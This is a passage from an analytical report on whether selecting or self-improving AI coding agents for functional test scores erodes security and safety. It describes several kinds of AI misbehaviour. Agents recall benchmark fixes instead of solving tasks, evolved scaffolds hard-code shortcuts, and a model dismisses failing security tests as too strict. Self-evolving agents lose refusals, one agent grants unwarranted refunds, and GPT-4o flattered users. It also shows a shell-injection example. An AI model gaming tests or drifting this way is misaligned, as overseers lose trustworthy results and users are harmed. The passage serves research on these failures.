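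In the earlier numerical example, a held-out test measures F, the tested quality, a second time. This corrects an inflated estimate of F, but neither a held-out test nor a larger test set provides new information about S, the omitted quality.

Comparing fewer candidates limits the damage when F and S conflict, but it also reduces the gain in both when they rise together. A developer can't tell which case applies without measuring S on at least some candidates.

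## Does choosing models for working code also give secure code?

Researchers have measured security better than any other property that model selection leaves out. Several benchmarks now run functional and security tests on the same code, so their results can show whether the models that write the most working code also write the most secure code. They should if untested properties improve along with tested ones, but they should do badly on security if selecting for tested properties makes untested ones worse.

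### How working code can be insecure

A functional test normally uses inputs that an honest user would enter, while an attacker looks for inputs that nobody expected. Suppose a program has to attach a disk to a folder using the system command `mount`. In Python, a programmer could write this in two ways:

```python
# Version A
subprocess.run("mount " + source + " " + target, shell=True)

# Version B
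subprocess.run(["mount", source, target])
```

If the source is an ordinary disk name such as `/data`, both versions do the same thing, so functional tests that use only such names cannot distinguish them. But version A sends a line of text to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the shell runs whatever follows a semicolon as a new command. If a user enters `/data; cat passwords.txt` as the source, version A also prints the password file. Version B treats the whole text as the name of a disk, finds no such disk and stops.

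Wu, Ge and colleagues (*Last Secure Code Benchmark*, 2026) gave six AI agents a Java task of this kind, whose description did not mention security. All six programs passed the 12 functional tests. Four agents passed the arguments as a list, as in version B. The other two, running Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, built a line of text for the shell, and the hidden attacks on their programs succeeded.

Secure-coding benchmarks have moved from short snippets to larger tasks. CWEval has 119 tasks that each need about ten lines of code. BaxBench asks for complete server applications and, as *MACGen* (2026) explains, runs expert-written attacks against them. SecRepoBench sets its tasks in real code repositories. The most useful figure from such benchmarks is the secure-pass rate, the share of tasks whose solution passes both the functional and the security tests. Security tests alone would reward an agent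 that wrote nothing, because an empty program has no vulnerabilities.

### SusVibes

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the SusVibes benchmark from vulnerabilities that developers of real projects had found and fixed. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI agent write it, with little review.) The first version, from December 2025, had 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects and covered 77 types of weakness. Zhao and colleagues made each task as follows, mostly with AI agents:

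1. Find a fix that also changed the project's tests. The tests it added become the security tests, and the tests that existed before it become the functional tests.
2. Go back to the version just before the fix and delete the whole feature that contained the flaw.
3. Write a request for the missing feature that describes what it should do and leaves out security.
4. Run the tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature must fail both sets, the vulnerable version must pass only the functional tests, and the fixed version must pass both.

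The last step ensures that the security tests detect at least the flaw that the human developer introduced.

One task came from Django, a framework for building websites, and asked for the function that checks a password. The secure version does a dummy calculation when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a function that returned immediately in that case. The function's results were all correct, but an attacker could measure the response times and learn which usernames exist.

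The first version of the study tested three agent scaffolds with three models. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) reprints the results below. The last column, added here, is the secure-pass rate divided by the functional pass rate.

| Scaffold and model | Functional pass rate (%) | Secure-pass rate (%) | Share of working solutions that were secure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0 | 10.5 | 17 |
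| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.0 | 6.0 | 14 |
| Claude Code, Kimi K2 | 43.5 | 8.0 | 18 |
| OpenHands, Kimi K2 | 37.0 | 9.0 | 24 |
| SWE-Agent, Kimi K2 | 22.5 | 6.0 | 27 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5 | 8.5 | 40 |
| SWE-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.5 | 7.0 | 36 |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.0 | 4.5 | 30 |

The agent that most often produced working code did so on 61 per cent of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure on only 10.5 per cent. This happened even though every agent received a general reminder to write secure code.

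The nine pairings rank in a similar order by function and by secure-pass rate, with a rank correlation of 0.64. But the order nearly reverses when they are ranked by the share of working solutions that were secure, which has a correlation of −0.80 with function. In the 2026 version of the study, which has 12 pairings, the correlations are similar, at 0.69 and −0.64.

Both figures are imperfect estimates of r. The secure-pass rate cannot exceed the functional pass rate, so an agent that completes more tasks has more chances to produce a secure solution, which raises the correlation. Using the share of working solutions that are secure can lower the correlation, because a weak agent probably completes only the easier tasks, and these may also be easier to make secure.

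A fairer comparison uses only the tasks that every model completed. On those tasks, Zhao and colleagues found in the 2026 version that 30.4 per cent of solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model on function, were secure. The figure was 22.0 per cent for Kimi K2, 21.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest on function. This is some evidence of a trade-off between function and security, but Gemini 2.5 Pro never completed more than 37 tasks with any scaffold, so its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is at most about four tasks per scaffold.

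The rates also do not describe ordinary code, because Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that human developers had got wrong. Those developers would have scored zero on the same tests, but most programming offers fewer chances for such mistakes. On the other hand, the security tests look for one known flaw per task, so a solution that passes them may still have others.

### Results for newer models

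In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of a research organisation called The Weather Report tested four newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash) on SusVibes and on CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short snippets. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved 83 to 95 per cent of the tasks, up from 44 to 61 per cent for an earlier generation. Only 24 to 36 per cent of the answers both worked and were free of the flaw being tested. In one of the tests, the model that wrote correct code most often was the least secure.

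Checkmarx, which paid for the study, sells software for finding security flaws and so has an interest in the result. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* says Kabanov's organisation kept full control of the design and conclusions. The company describes the 24 to 36 per cent as a share of the working code, not of all the answers, but almost all the code worked, so the two readings differ by at most about 7 points.

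Wu and colleagues' benchmark, LSCBench, gave similar results in October 2026. Its 450 tasks are based on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages and range from filling in one function to rebuilding much of a project. Across six models, functional pass rates ranged from 73.6 to 91.3 per cent and secure-pass rates from 16.4 to 25.1 per cent. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional pass rate and the lowest secure-pass rate. Claude Fable 5 had the highest secure-pass rate and the second-highest functional pass rate, 0.2 points behind Kimi-K3.

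These rates are low partly because Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities whose fixes changed many lines and files, and did not tell the agents that security mattered. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a functional pass rate of 94.2 per cent and a secure-pass rate of 86.7 per cent on another set of 48 tasks. The size of the gap between functional and secure pass rates therefore depends heavily on the tasks.

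The answer also depends on the type of weakness. In LSCBench, the agents' secure-pass rate was 34.3 per cent for memory safety, which covers faults such as reading past the end of a list, but only 0.7 per cent for tasks that risked revealing private information. Wu and colleagues suggest that a good programmer checks the length of a list without being told to, but that a functional description doesn't specify which data to withhold. Some aspects of security may therefore improve with general coding skill while others do not, and a single r for "security" would hide the difference.

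### A vendor's leaderboard

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, runs SusVibes on new models as they appear. Its figures come from a vendor, but they cover more models than any other SusVibes results, and the company has looked closely at how agents obtain their scores.

Many agents did not work out the fixes themselves. In the most extreme case in *Agent Security League*, Compagna found that an agent had retrieved existing fixes for 163 of the 200 tasks, largely from the project's own history. This raised its secure-pass rate from 1.5 to 64 per cent. Endor Labs then blocked access to the history. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports a later audit in which 137 of 182 confirmed cases of cheating involved a model recalling a fix from its training data. Some solutions reproduced long comments word for word, or cited the official number of a vulnerability that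 did not appear in the task. There is nothing wrong with a programmer remembering a known fix, but a score earned this way is weak evidence of how the model will handle an unpublished flaw.

Removing recalled solutions can change which model has the higher secure-pass rate. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, September 2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5.1. With recalled solutions included, Opus 5 had the higher rate, 46.4 per cent to 41.3. Without them, Fable 5.1 led 37.4 per cent to 32.4, and its functional pass rate of 87.2 per cent was also the highest on the leaderboard.

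Compagna also found 21 SusVibes tasks with overly strict tests, a problem SWE-bench shares. Some tests required the exact wording of an error message, so a secure program with a different message failed. Endor Labs leaves these tasks out of its scores, and the SusVibes researchers have since revised many of their tests.

### Choosing the functional leader

These results show what would have happened if someone had picked the candidate with the highest functional pass rate and ignored security. All figures except the correlations are percentages.

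| Pool | Candidates | Rank correlation, function and secure-pass rate | Functional leader's secure-pass rate | Average of the pool | Best in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, first version | 9 | 0.64 | 10.5 | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| SusVibes, 2026 version | 12 | 0.69 | 11.8 | 8.4 | 12.9 |
| Endor Labs, June 2026 | 21 | 0.63 | 24.0 or 11.2 (tie) | 13.4 | 24.0 |
| LSCBench | 6 | 0.09 | 16.4 | 21.3 | 25.1 |

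In both versions of SusVibes, picking the model with the best functional score gave a higher secure-pass rate than picking at random. In LSCBench, the same rule picked Kimi-K3, which had the lowest secure-pass rate of the six models. That result depends entirely on Kimi-K3, since the rank correlation between functional score and secure-pass rate is 0.90 among the other five. Six models are too few to tell whether Kimi-K3 is an exception or whether selecting strongly for function tends to favor models like it.

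Models that do equally well on functional tests can differ greatly in how often their code is secure. On Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both had functional pass rates of 84.9 per cent with the Cursor scaffold, but GPT-5.5's secure-pass rate was more than twice as high.

The positive correlation on that leaderboard also comes mostly from the weaker candidates. Among the 14 pairings that solved more than 60 per cent of the tasks, the rank correlation is zero. The narrower range of scores may partly explain this, and removing two pairings that used OpenAI's Codex scaffold raises the correlation to 0.43. But these 14 are the candidates a buyer would seriously consider, and their functional scores were little help in finding a secure one.

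### The cost of asking for security

If function and security compete, telling an agent to attend to security should make its code work less often. Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of hint on top of their general reminder. They either had the agent pick the likely weaknesses from a long list before it started or told it which weakness the task involved. In the first version of the study, these hints lowered functional correctness by about 7 points and did not raise the secure-pass rate. The table shows the 2026 results and those of later studies.

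| Agent or model | Added instruction | Functional pass rate (%) | Secure-pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | Pick likely weaknesses | 57.0 → 50.0 | 11.8 → 14.5 |
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | Avoid a named weakness | 57.0 → 55.4 | 11.8 → 15.1 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General reminder | 94.2 → 88.8 | 86.7 → 87.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | General reminder | 89.1 → 87.6 | 24.7 → 46.2 |
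| Qwen3.8-Max | General reminder | 89.3 → 91.8 | 22.0 → 37.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | General reminder | 87.1 → 87.6 | 21.3 → 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General reminder | 73.6 → 70.4 | 18.0 → 19.1 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, picking weaknesses from the list produced five more secure solutions across 186 tasks but 13 fewer working ones. Zhao and colleagues found that some insecure solutions became secure while some secure ones stopped working, so the two effects partly cancelled out.

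The last four rows come from LSCBench, where Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code that was secure as well as functional. For three of the four models, that sentence raised the secure-pass rate by 15 to 21 points with almost no loss of function. These models could evidently write much more secure code than they did by default. The added sentence did little for weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data to withhold.

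Kabanov's results were less encouraging. A general reminder added only 1 to 8 points on the repository tasks, and asking the models to reason harder halved the number of working solutions without improving security. Having the model list possible threats before writing code raised the secure-pass rate to between 43 and 49 per cent. Adding a security review afterwards raised it to between 47 and 56 per cent, but the extra steps cost four to five times as much as generating the code alone. In some cases, the model wrote down the exact defence it needed and then left it out of the program, so secure coding seems to depend at least as much on whether a model habitually applies defences as on whether it knows them.

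### Three claims about security

Reports on these benchmarks often conflate three claims: that code security is low, that it lags behind functional correctness, and that selecting models for functional correctness lowers it.

There is good evidence that working code is often insecure when the task has a known security trap. In every large test on repository tasks, most working solutions contained the flaw, even with the best models of 2026. The rate of insecure code in everyday programming is still unknown.

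Whether security lags behind function depends on how one measures the gap. A secure-pass rate can never be higher than the functional pass rate, so a gap alone proves little, and the trend is more informative. Lagonsin gives a functional pass rate of 44 to 61 per cent for the earlier generation, which matches the range for Claude Sonnet 4 in the first SusVibes study, where the secure-pass rate was 6 to 12.5 per cent. If those results are the baseline, functional pass rates rose by a factor of about 1.7 and secure-pass rates by a factor of about three. The gap grew in percentage points, but a larger share of the working code was secure. Some of this gain may come from models having memorised published fixes.

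In Endor Labs' figures, which exclude recalled solutions for the newer models, function and security improved at different times. With Claude Code as the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 33 percentage points more of the tasks than Claude Sonnet 4, but for both models between 13 and 14 per cent of the working solutions were secure. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 had the same functional pass rate, 73.7 per cent, while the secure-pass rate rose from 14.5 to 32.4 per cent. The company had planned changes to its tests and scoring between those two runs, which may explain part of the rise. By contrast, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the average security pass rate at 56 per cent across more than 100 models and says it has not changed in four years. Veracode also sells security tools, and its average includes many models that are far from the best.

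None of these studies shows that selecting for function lowers security. They compare finished products that differ in size, training data and the effort their developers put into security, so a low secure-pass rate could have many causes. Veracode reports that models built for coding average 51 per cent, slightly below the overall figure. This could be because training for function harms security, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Claude Fable 5.1 led on both scores in September, so the functional leader need not be insecure.

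Wu and colleagues' security experts read 20 of Kimi-K3's failed attempts and found one pattern that resembles a trade-off. They concluded that the model treated the functional description as complete and did nothing beyond it. When its own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes decided that the test was too strict. A process that rewards only functional passes would not penalize this habit, but reading the attempts cannot show that such a process caused it.

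An experiment could settle the causal claim by changing only the selection rule. Researchers would generate 100 variants of one agent by the same procedure, select the one with the highest functional score, and run hidden security tests on all of them. They would compare the selected variant's security with the pool's average, using tasks that every variant completed, and repeat the experiment with new pools. If r were −0.3, as in the numerical example, 20 repetitions would usually be enough to detect the harm. If r were −0.1, about 125 repetitions would be needed, and more if the security tests were noisy. Varying the number of candidates would show whether the harm grows with selection pressure.

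Such an experiment would still cover only selection from a fixed pool. Testing a loop that edits its own candidates would mean comparing it with a control run that makes similar edits but accepts them at random. Studies that evolve agents using only functional tests come closer to this design than any comparison of finished models does.

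## What happens to safety when agents are improved automatically?

To test whether selecting agents for function makes them less secure, researchers can measure a single agent's safety before and after an automatic loop improves its performance on known tests.

### Evolving a scaffold on functional tests alone

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test while developing Harmony Harness, a system for evolving agent scaffolds. As in Self-Harness, a single fixed model (here Gemini 3.6 Flash) attempts the tasks and edits the scaffold in response to its failures. The first scaffold is a simple program that lets the model read and write files and run commands. The loop scores each edited version on a set of coding tasks and keeps it if it beats an existing version.

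Yu and colleagues divided tasks from SecRepoBench and BaxBench into three equal groups, of 30 tasks each for SecRepoBench and 28 each for BaxBench. The loop received results only from the first group. The second contained new tasks of familiar types, and the third contained unfamiliar types, such as kinds of crash absent from the first group. Every reported rate is an average of three runs.

For one comparison, they used an existing system called Meta-Harness and scored its scaffolds only on functional tests, so security was an omitted property. The table shows the change in each rate from the original scaffold, in percentage points. The security pass rate is the share of tasks on which a known exploit fails, whether or not the code works.

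| Tasks | Functional pass rate | Security pass rate | Secure-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecRepoBench, used for selection | +6.6 | +3.3 | +10.0 |
| SecRepoBench, new but familiar | 0.0 | −6.7 | 0.0 |
| SecRepoBench, unfamiliar | 0.0 | −3.4 | 0.0 |
| BaxBench, used for selection | +10.7 | +3.6 | +3.5 |
| BaxBench, new but familiar | +1.9 | +3.6 | +7.1 |
| BaxBench, unfamiliar | +3.6 | −7.1 | −3.6 |

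Security improved slightly on the tasks used for selection and got worse on unfamiliar ones. But each task accounts for about 3.5 points, so the losses on unfamiliar tasks amount to one task on SecRepoBench and two on BaxBench. If chance alone changed six results out of 30, each equally likely to go either way, the net change would typically be about 2.4 tasks, or 8 points, in a single run and nearly 5 points in an average of three runs. It is also unclear how much the three runs differed. An average of three runs should equal a whole number of tasks only about a third of the time, but all 54 SecRepoBench rates in the main comparison do.

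These results therefore suggest that the small security gain did not transfer reliably. They are weaker evidence that selecting for function harms security, because the functional gains hardly transferred either. On new SecRepoBench tasks, function did not improve at all, so the loop cannot have gained function there by giving up security. The main comparison also had no control loop that accepted similar edits at random, so even a clear security loss could have come from repeated editing rather than selection.

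### Adding security to the score

The obvious remedy is to include the security tests in the score. Yu and colleagues tried this in several ways, one of which used the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a system that evolves a coding agent's own code, and combined function and security into a single number. The table shows the gains in the security pass rate, in percentage points, and how much of them remained on unfamiliar tasks.

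| System and score | SecRepoBench, selection → unfamiliar | Retention | BaxBench, selection → unfamiliar | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, security only | 13.3 → 3.3 | 25% | 17.9 → 3.6 | 20% |
| Meta-Harness, both | 16.6 → 3.3 | 20% | 14.3 → 3.6 | 25% |
| DGM, both in one number | 20.0 → 0.0 | 0% | 10.7 → 3.6 | 34% |
| Harmony Harness, both | 36.6 → 20.0 | 55% | 21.4 → 10.7 | 50% |

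DGM gained 20 points of security on the SecRepoBench tasks used for selection, but none of that gain carried over to tasks of unfamiliar types. On both benchmarks, security gains also failed to carry over to new tasks of familiar types, so unfamiliar bugs can't fully explain the result. The loop had probably fitted its scaffolds to the particular tasks used for selection.

Harmony Harness did much better, although DGM and the second version of Meta-Harness also had both kinds of test. It keeps several scaffolds at once, each the best found so far for a different balance of function and security. It stores general methods separately from those that suit only one benchmark, and uses one type of edit to find benchmark-specific assumptions and move or replace them. The final agent also plans a separate sequence of steps for each task.

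These features seem to matter at least as much as the tests. On new SecRepoBench tasks, the original scaffold had an average secure-pass rate of 43.3 per cent. A loop that rewrote the whole scaffold at once reduced this to 35.0, while separate edits to the tools, the instructions and the control logic raised it to 58.3. Adding the planning step raised it further, to 76.7. Some of the improvement may come from more computation, since the evolved BaxBench agent used about 63,000 tokens (small pieces of text) per task and the original used 32,000.

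Retention also depends on the measure. Harmony Harness's secure-pass rate rose by 30 points on both the SecRepoBench tasks used for selection and the unfamiliar ones, a retention of 100 per cent. On BaxBench, its retention was 43 per cent by the same measure. DGM's secure-pass rate rose by 13 to 14 points on the tasks used for selection and fell by about one task on the unfamiliar ones.

Guo, Patir and colleagues (*PRECEPT*, 2026) had more success with security tests. They first showed that coding agents learn little from a single correction. Three agents fixed 85.7 per cent of their security flaws when they saw the failing test. But in a new session they made the same type of mistake in 26.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 27.5 per cent for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

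Guo and colleagues then built a loop that revises a library of written security principles, which the agent consults during each task. The system tests each revision in new runs of the agent with and without it. It accepts the revision only if results improve and the agent's functional pass rate is not clearly more than 3 points below the original agent's. On new task families, the share of working code that was secure rose from 79.7–81.9 per cent to 97.1–98.5 per cent, and the agents produced working code at least as often as before. These tasks came from the same benchmark as the training tasks, so they were probably closer to Yu and colleagues' familiar tasks than to their unfamiliar ones.

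The model chosen to edit the scaffold can also affect safety in ways that a usefulness score would not show. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) describes a search for scaffolds that protect agents from attack. In one experiment, four different models each designed a scaffold for the same agent model. The resulting agents were about equally useful but varied widely in safety.

### A perfect score and insecure code

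One variant of Yu and colleagues' loop produced a scaffold that passed every functional and security test on the 30 SecRepoBench tasks used for selection. The original scaffold had passed both kinds of test on only 46.7 per cent of those tasks. In this variant, the model that proposed edits could read the grader's raw error output, and the loop accepted any scaffold whose functional pass rate did not fall. But Yu and colleagues found that the code the winning scaffold produced was not secure. The agent cannot have reached 100 per cent by altering the files that determined its score, because it had no access to them.

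A more common failure was to write the answers into the scaffold. In their DGM runs, Yu and colleagues repeatedly found scaffolds that assumed every task contained the same bug. One assumed each bug was a read past the end of a block of memory, reached through code that decodes text. Another worked through a list of fixes for writes past the end of a block. These guesses were right often enough on the selection tasks for the loop to accept them, but they did not help with other bugs. This explains why DGM's security gains did not carry over.

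Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measured how much of the improvement in evolved scaffolds comes from such shortcuts. They divide the gain on the tasks used for selection into three parts:

gain = overfitting + extra computing + remainder

Researchers measure overfitting by disabling every shortcut they can find and seeing how far the score drops. They measure the effect of extra computing by giving the original scaffold the same computing budget as the evolved one, for instance by running it ten times and taking a majority vote. The gain that remains after subtracting both effects is an upper limit on real improvement, because they may have missed some shortcuts.

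Out of 35 research-level mathematics questions, one evolved scaffold answered 18 more than the original did. Shortcuts accounted for 14 of these and extra computing for two, which leaves at most two that might reflect a better scaffold. Ding and colleagues tested 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution system, and 21 showed a significant gain. On average, overfitting explained 54 per cent of that gain and extra computing 14 per cent.

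The main shortcut in the mathematics benchmark came from a flaw in the questions. In 21 of the 35 questions, one option was that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proved, and this option was right every time. All three evolution systems found the pattern. One wrote code to detect the option, while the other two added instructions to choose it.

The held-out test did not expose the shortcut because its questions had the same flaw. One small model with an evolved scaffold scored 60 per cent on the test, but it correctly answered all 53 questions that contained the telltale option and only 22 of the other 71.

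In a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the winning scaffold evolved for the smallest language model never called the model. It was a 503-line program of fixed rules, such as where to look for a tomato, and it completed every task used for selection. Evolved scaffolds also scored nearly perfectly on held-out tasks, including types of task that Ding and colleagues had excluded from the search. A stronger model wrote the rules, possibly with prior knowledge of how the benchmark worked.

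Overfitting was less of a problem in software engineering. On SWE-bench Verified, detected shortcuts never explained more than 23 per cent of a significant gain. But finding no shortcuts does not guarantee that a scaffold will work on other tasks. Two of the evolved scaffolds had no detected shortcuts but still did worse than the originals on held-out tasks.

Other studies disagree about how well evolved scaffolds transfer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) used 45 tasks for evolution, 10 for choosing the best scaffold and 34 for the final test. Pass rates on the final test changed by between −1.4 and +1.2 points, with no significant gain. By contrast, *Raven* (2026) reports that scaffolds evolved for one open-weight model improved its held-out results on all seven benchmarks, by up to 15.4 points. Those scaffolds corrected general faults, such as finishing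 too early or running out of time to reason. These results concern only function, so they can't show how the evolved scaffolds affected safety.

### MetaVul's search for shortcuts

In *MetaVul*, Ceka, Garg and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in their evolved scaffolds and found none. Their agents look for security flaws in existing code and do not write code themselves. Each test pairs a vulnerable function with its fixed version. The agent gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second, so it can't succeed by calling everything vulnerable.

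The loop used 202 pairs for selection, and Ceka and colleagues kept another 430 as a held-out test. In four runs with different models, accuracy rose by 11.4 to 23.3 points on the selection pairs and by 5.6 to 25.8 points on the held-out pairs. The held-out figures are for the best of up to five shortlisted scaffolds in each run, so luck may have raised them a little. But the shortlists also produced gains with four models that were not used in the evolution, so overfitting to one model or one set of pairs is unlikely to explain the results.

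To guard against shortcuts, Ceka and colleagues hid the held-out pairs from the model proposing edits. They then had a language model check the text of all 44 scaffolds for leaked labels, worked examples, hints about the data and instructions that favoured one verdict. The 11 shortlisted scaffolds all received the top score for avoiding such content. These scaffolds also flagged 31 to 49 per cent fewer functions than the originals, so they had not improved by flagging more code.

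A reader that sees only a scaffold's text might miss a subtle shortcut. Disabling suspicious parts and rerunning the tests, as Ding and colleagues do, would be a stronger check. Still, the held-out gains and the clean inspection support each other. Together they show that a selection loop does not always produce scaffolds full of benchmark tricks.

As the loop raised accuracy on pairs, the agents generally missed more vulnerabilities, a drawback the inspection was not designed to find. In a test with GPT-4o on 435 pairs, one evolved scaffold correctly judged 103 pairs, up from 74. It raised 144 false alarms, down from 234, but found only 186 of the 435 vulnerable functions, down from 252. This may suit a team overwhelmed by false alarms, but not one that needs to catch as many flaws as possible. Only 10 of the 40 evolved scaffolds became better at locating the flaw.

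Ceka and colleagues measured and reported all these changes, so the changes are not blind spots. But they show that a score can improve without any trick while something that matters to some users gets worse.

### Agents that learn from experience

The largest recorded safety losses come from agents that learn from their own work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied four things such agents can change: the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). Only the workflow experiment involved a clear choice among competing candidates.

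In that experiment, a system called AFlow searched for a better way to solve short Python problems. Starting from a workflow that generated a single answer, it tried variations for 20 rounds and scored them on whether the code worked. Shao and colleagues then gave the original and winning workflows a separate set of requests for harmful code. The original refused 36.3 per cent of them and the winner refused 5.6 per cent.

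The winning workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers and had the model combine them or pick the best. Shao and colleagues found that this last step tended to favor detailed answers, and a complete malicious program is more detailed than a refusal or a harmless imitation.

A simple calculation suggests that this could account for most of the drop. If each attempt had an independent 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, and the workflow refused only when all three attempts did, it would refuse 4.8 per cent of requests, close to the observed 5.6 per cent. But three attempts at one request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the final step may also have made some answers more harmful.

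Selecting for task performance did produce a less safe agent here, but the study compares only one winning workflow with its starting point. To show that higher-scoring workflows tend to be less safe, Shao and colleagues would have needed to test the losing workflows too. Any workflow that picks the fullest of three answers might refuse less, even one chosen at random. An instruction to consider safety in the final step helped only slightly, raising refusals to 13.1 per cent.

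The memory experiments produced an even larger drop. A coding agent worked through real software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and make its own decision raised refusals to 66.9 per cent.

In another experiment, a customer service agent learned from simulated customers' ratings. Its behaviour stayed stable for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to give refunds too readily. The ratings measured customer satisfaction but not the cost to the company. This blind spot was in the agent's feedback rather than in model selection, since no process compared rival versions of the agent.

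Shao and colleagues also found that agents often built insecure tools and reused them. Across eight models, 65.5 per cent of test cases ended unsafely. But the study didn't include a comparison with agents that don't reuse tools, so we can't conclude that self-improvement made the agents less safe.

### Safety losses from harmless tasks

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that safety can fall without any selection among candidates. (This is a different team from the one that built SusVibes.) The agents completed ordinary tasks on websites or in simulated homes, stored lessons from them, and retrieved up to three lessons for each new task. None of the stored tasks was harmful, and the models' weights did not change.

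The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks from three safety benchmarks, testing seven models with a fixed store of experience. The share of harmful tasks that succeeded rose in all 21 comparisons. On a web benchmark, for example, it rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Longer prompts alone can change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control in which they removed the stored experience and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks that succeeded, this time for agents that kept adding to their experience as they worked.

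| Model | Before | With stored experience | Longer instructions, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer instructions had little effect, so the content of the experience must be responsible. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which an agent's behaviour had changed from safe to unsafe and found that the lessons mostly described how to complete tasks. An agent whose memory is full of completed tasks seems more likely to complete the next one, even when it should refuse.

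A drop in measured safety can partly reflect a rise in ability. In the simulated homes, between 18 and 39 per cent of the changes occurred because the stored experience helped an agent produce correctly formatted commands. The agent had previously failed at the harmful task because of formatting errors that might also have made it fail at a harmless one.

Adding memories of refusals to harmful requests kept the agents safer, but they then completed fewer ordinary tasks. This trade-off arose from what the agents remembered, not from a loop that scored versions of the agent and discarded the safer ones. A safety test before each memory update could still have caught the problem, though the lack of one did not cause it.

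*SEABench* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents that update themselves. Across 720 tests, task completion rose from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent after the updates, but safety failures also increased. The tests came from a system that searches for situations in which an agent's updates lead to unsafe behaviour, so the results don't show how often higher task completion would come with more safety failures in ordinary use.

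### Whether losses build up over many rounds

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, makes the strongest case for a general decline in safety, arguing that "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away". In its example, an agent loses 1 per cent of its safety in each generation, which is too little to notice, but after 50 generations it has lost about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, is more cautious. It says that safety may decline when agents are selected without the relevant safety constraints, but it does not claim that safety and usefulness are necessarily opposed.

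The arithmetic in the first survey assumes that every generation moves in the same direction, and experiments show several patterns. Shao and colleagues found that safety declined gradually over 200 training steps in models trained on self-generated tasks. The customer service agent changed suddenly after one refund. In the agents that Zhao and colleagues studied, safety fell early and then levelled off, though it fell further in runs of more than 800 steps.

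Safety losses can also reverse. *DoppelVet* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents updated their own programs for ten generations, with no monitoring and no way to restore an earlier version. Under the original acceptance rule, 47.4 per cent of runs accepted at least one harmful update. Safety got worse at some point in 30.4 per cent of runs but was still worse at the end in only 7.8 per cent, so about three quarters of the runs that had become less safe must have recovered as later updates replaced earlier ones.

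The researchers then added a check that compared the safety of each proposed version with that of its predecessor. With the check, only 0.9 per cent of runs accepted a harmful update, and none ended less safe than it began. The check still allowed 89.6 per cent of the safe updates, so in this experiment the agents could keep improving without a lasting loss of safety.

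## Can a missing test be discovered before release?

Release tests catch only problems in the properties they measure, so someone has to notice that a test is missing before anyone can add it. Even then, it may not be added. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT with a fault that its staff had discussed but that no release test measured.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

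In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for responses like those that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

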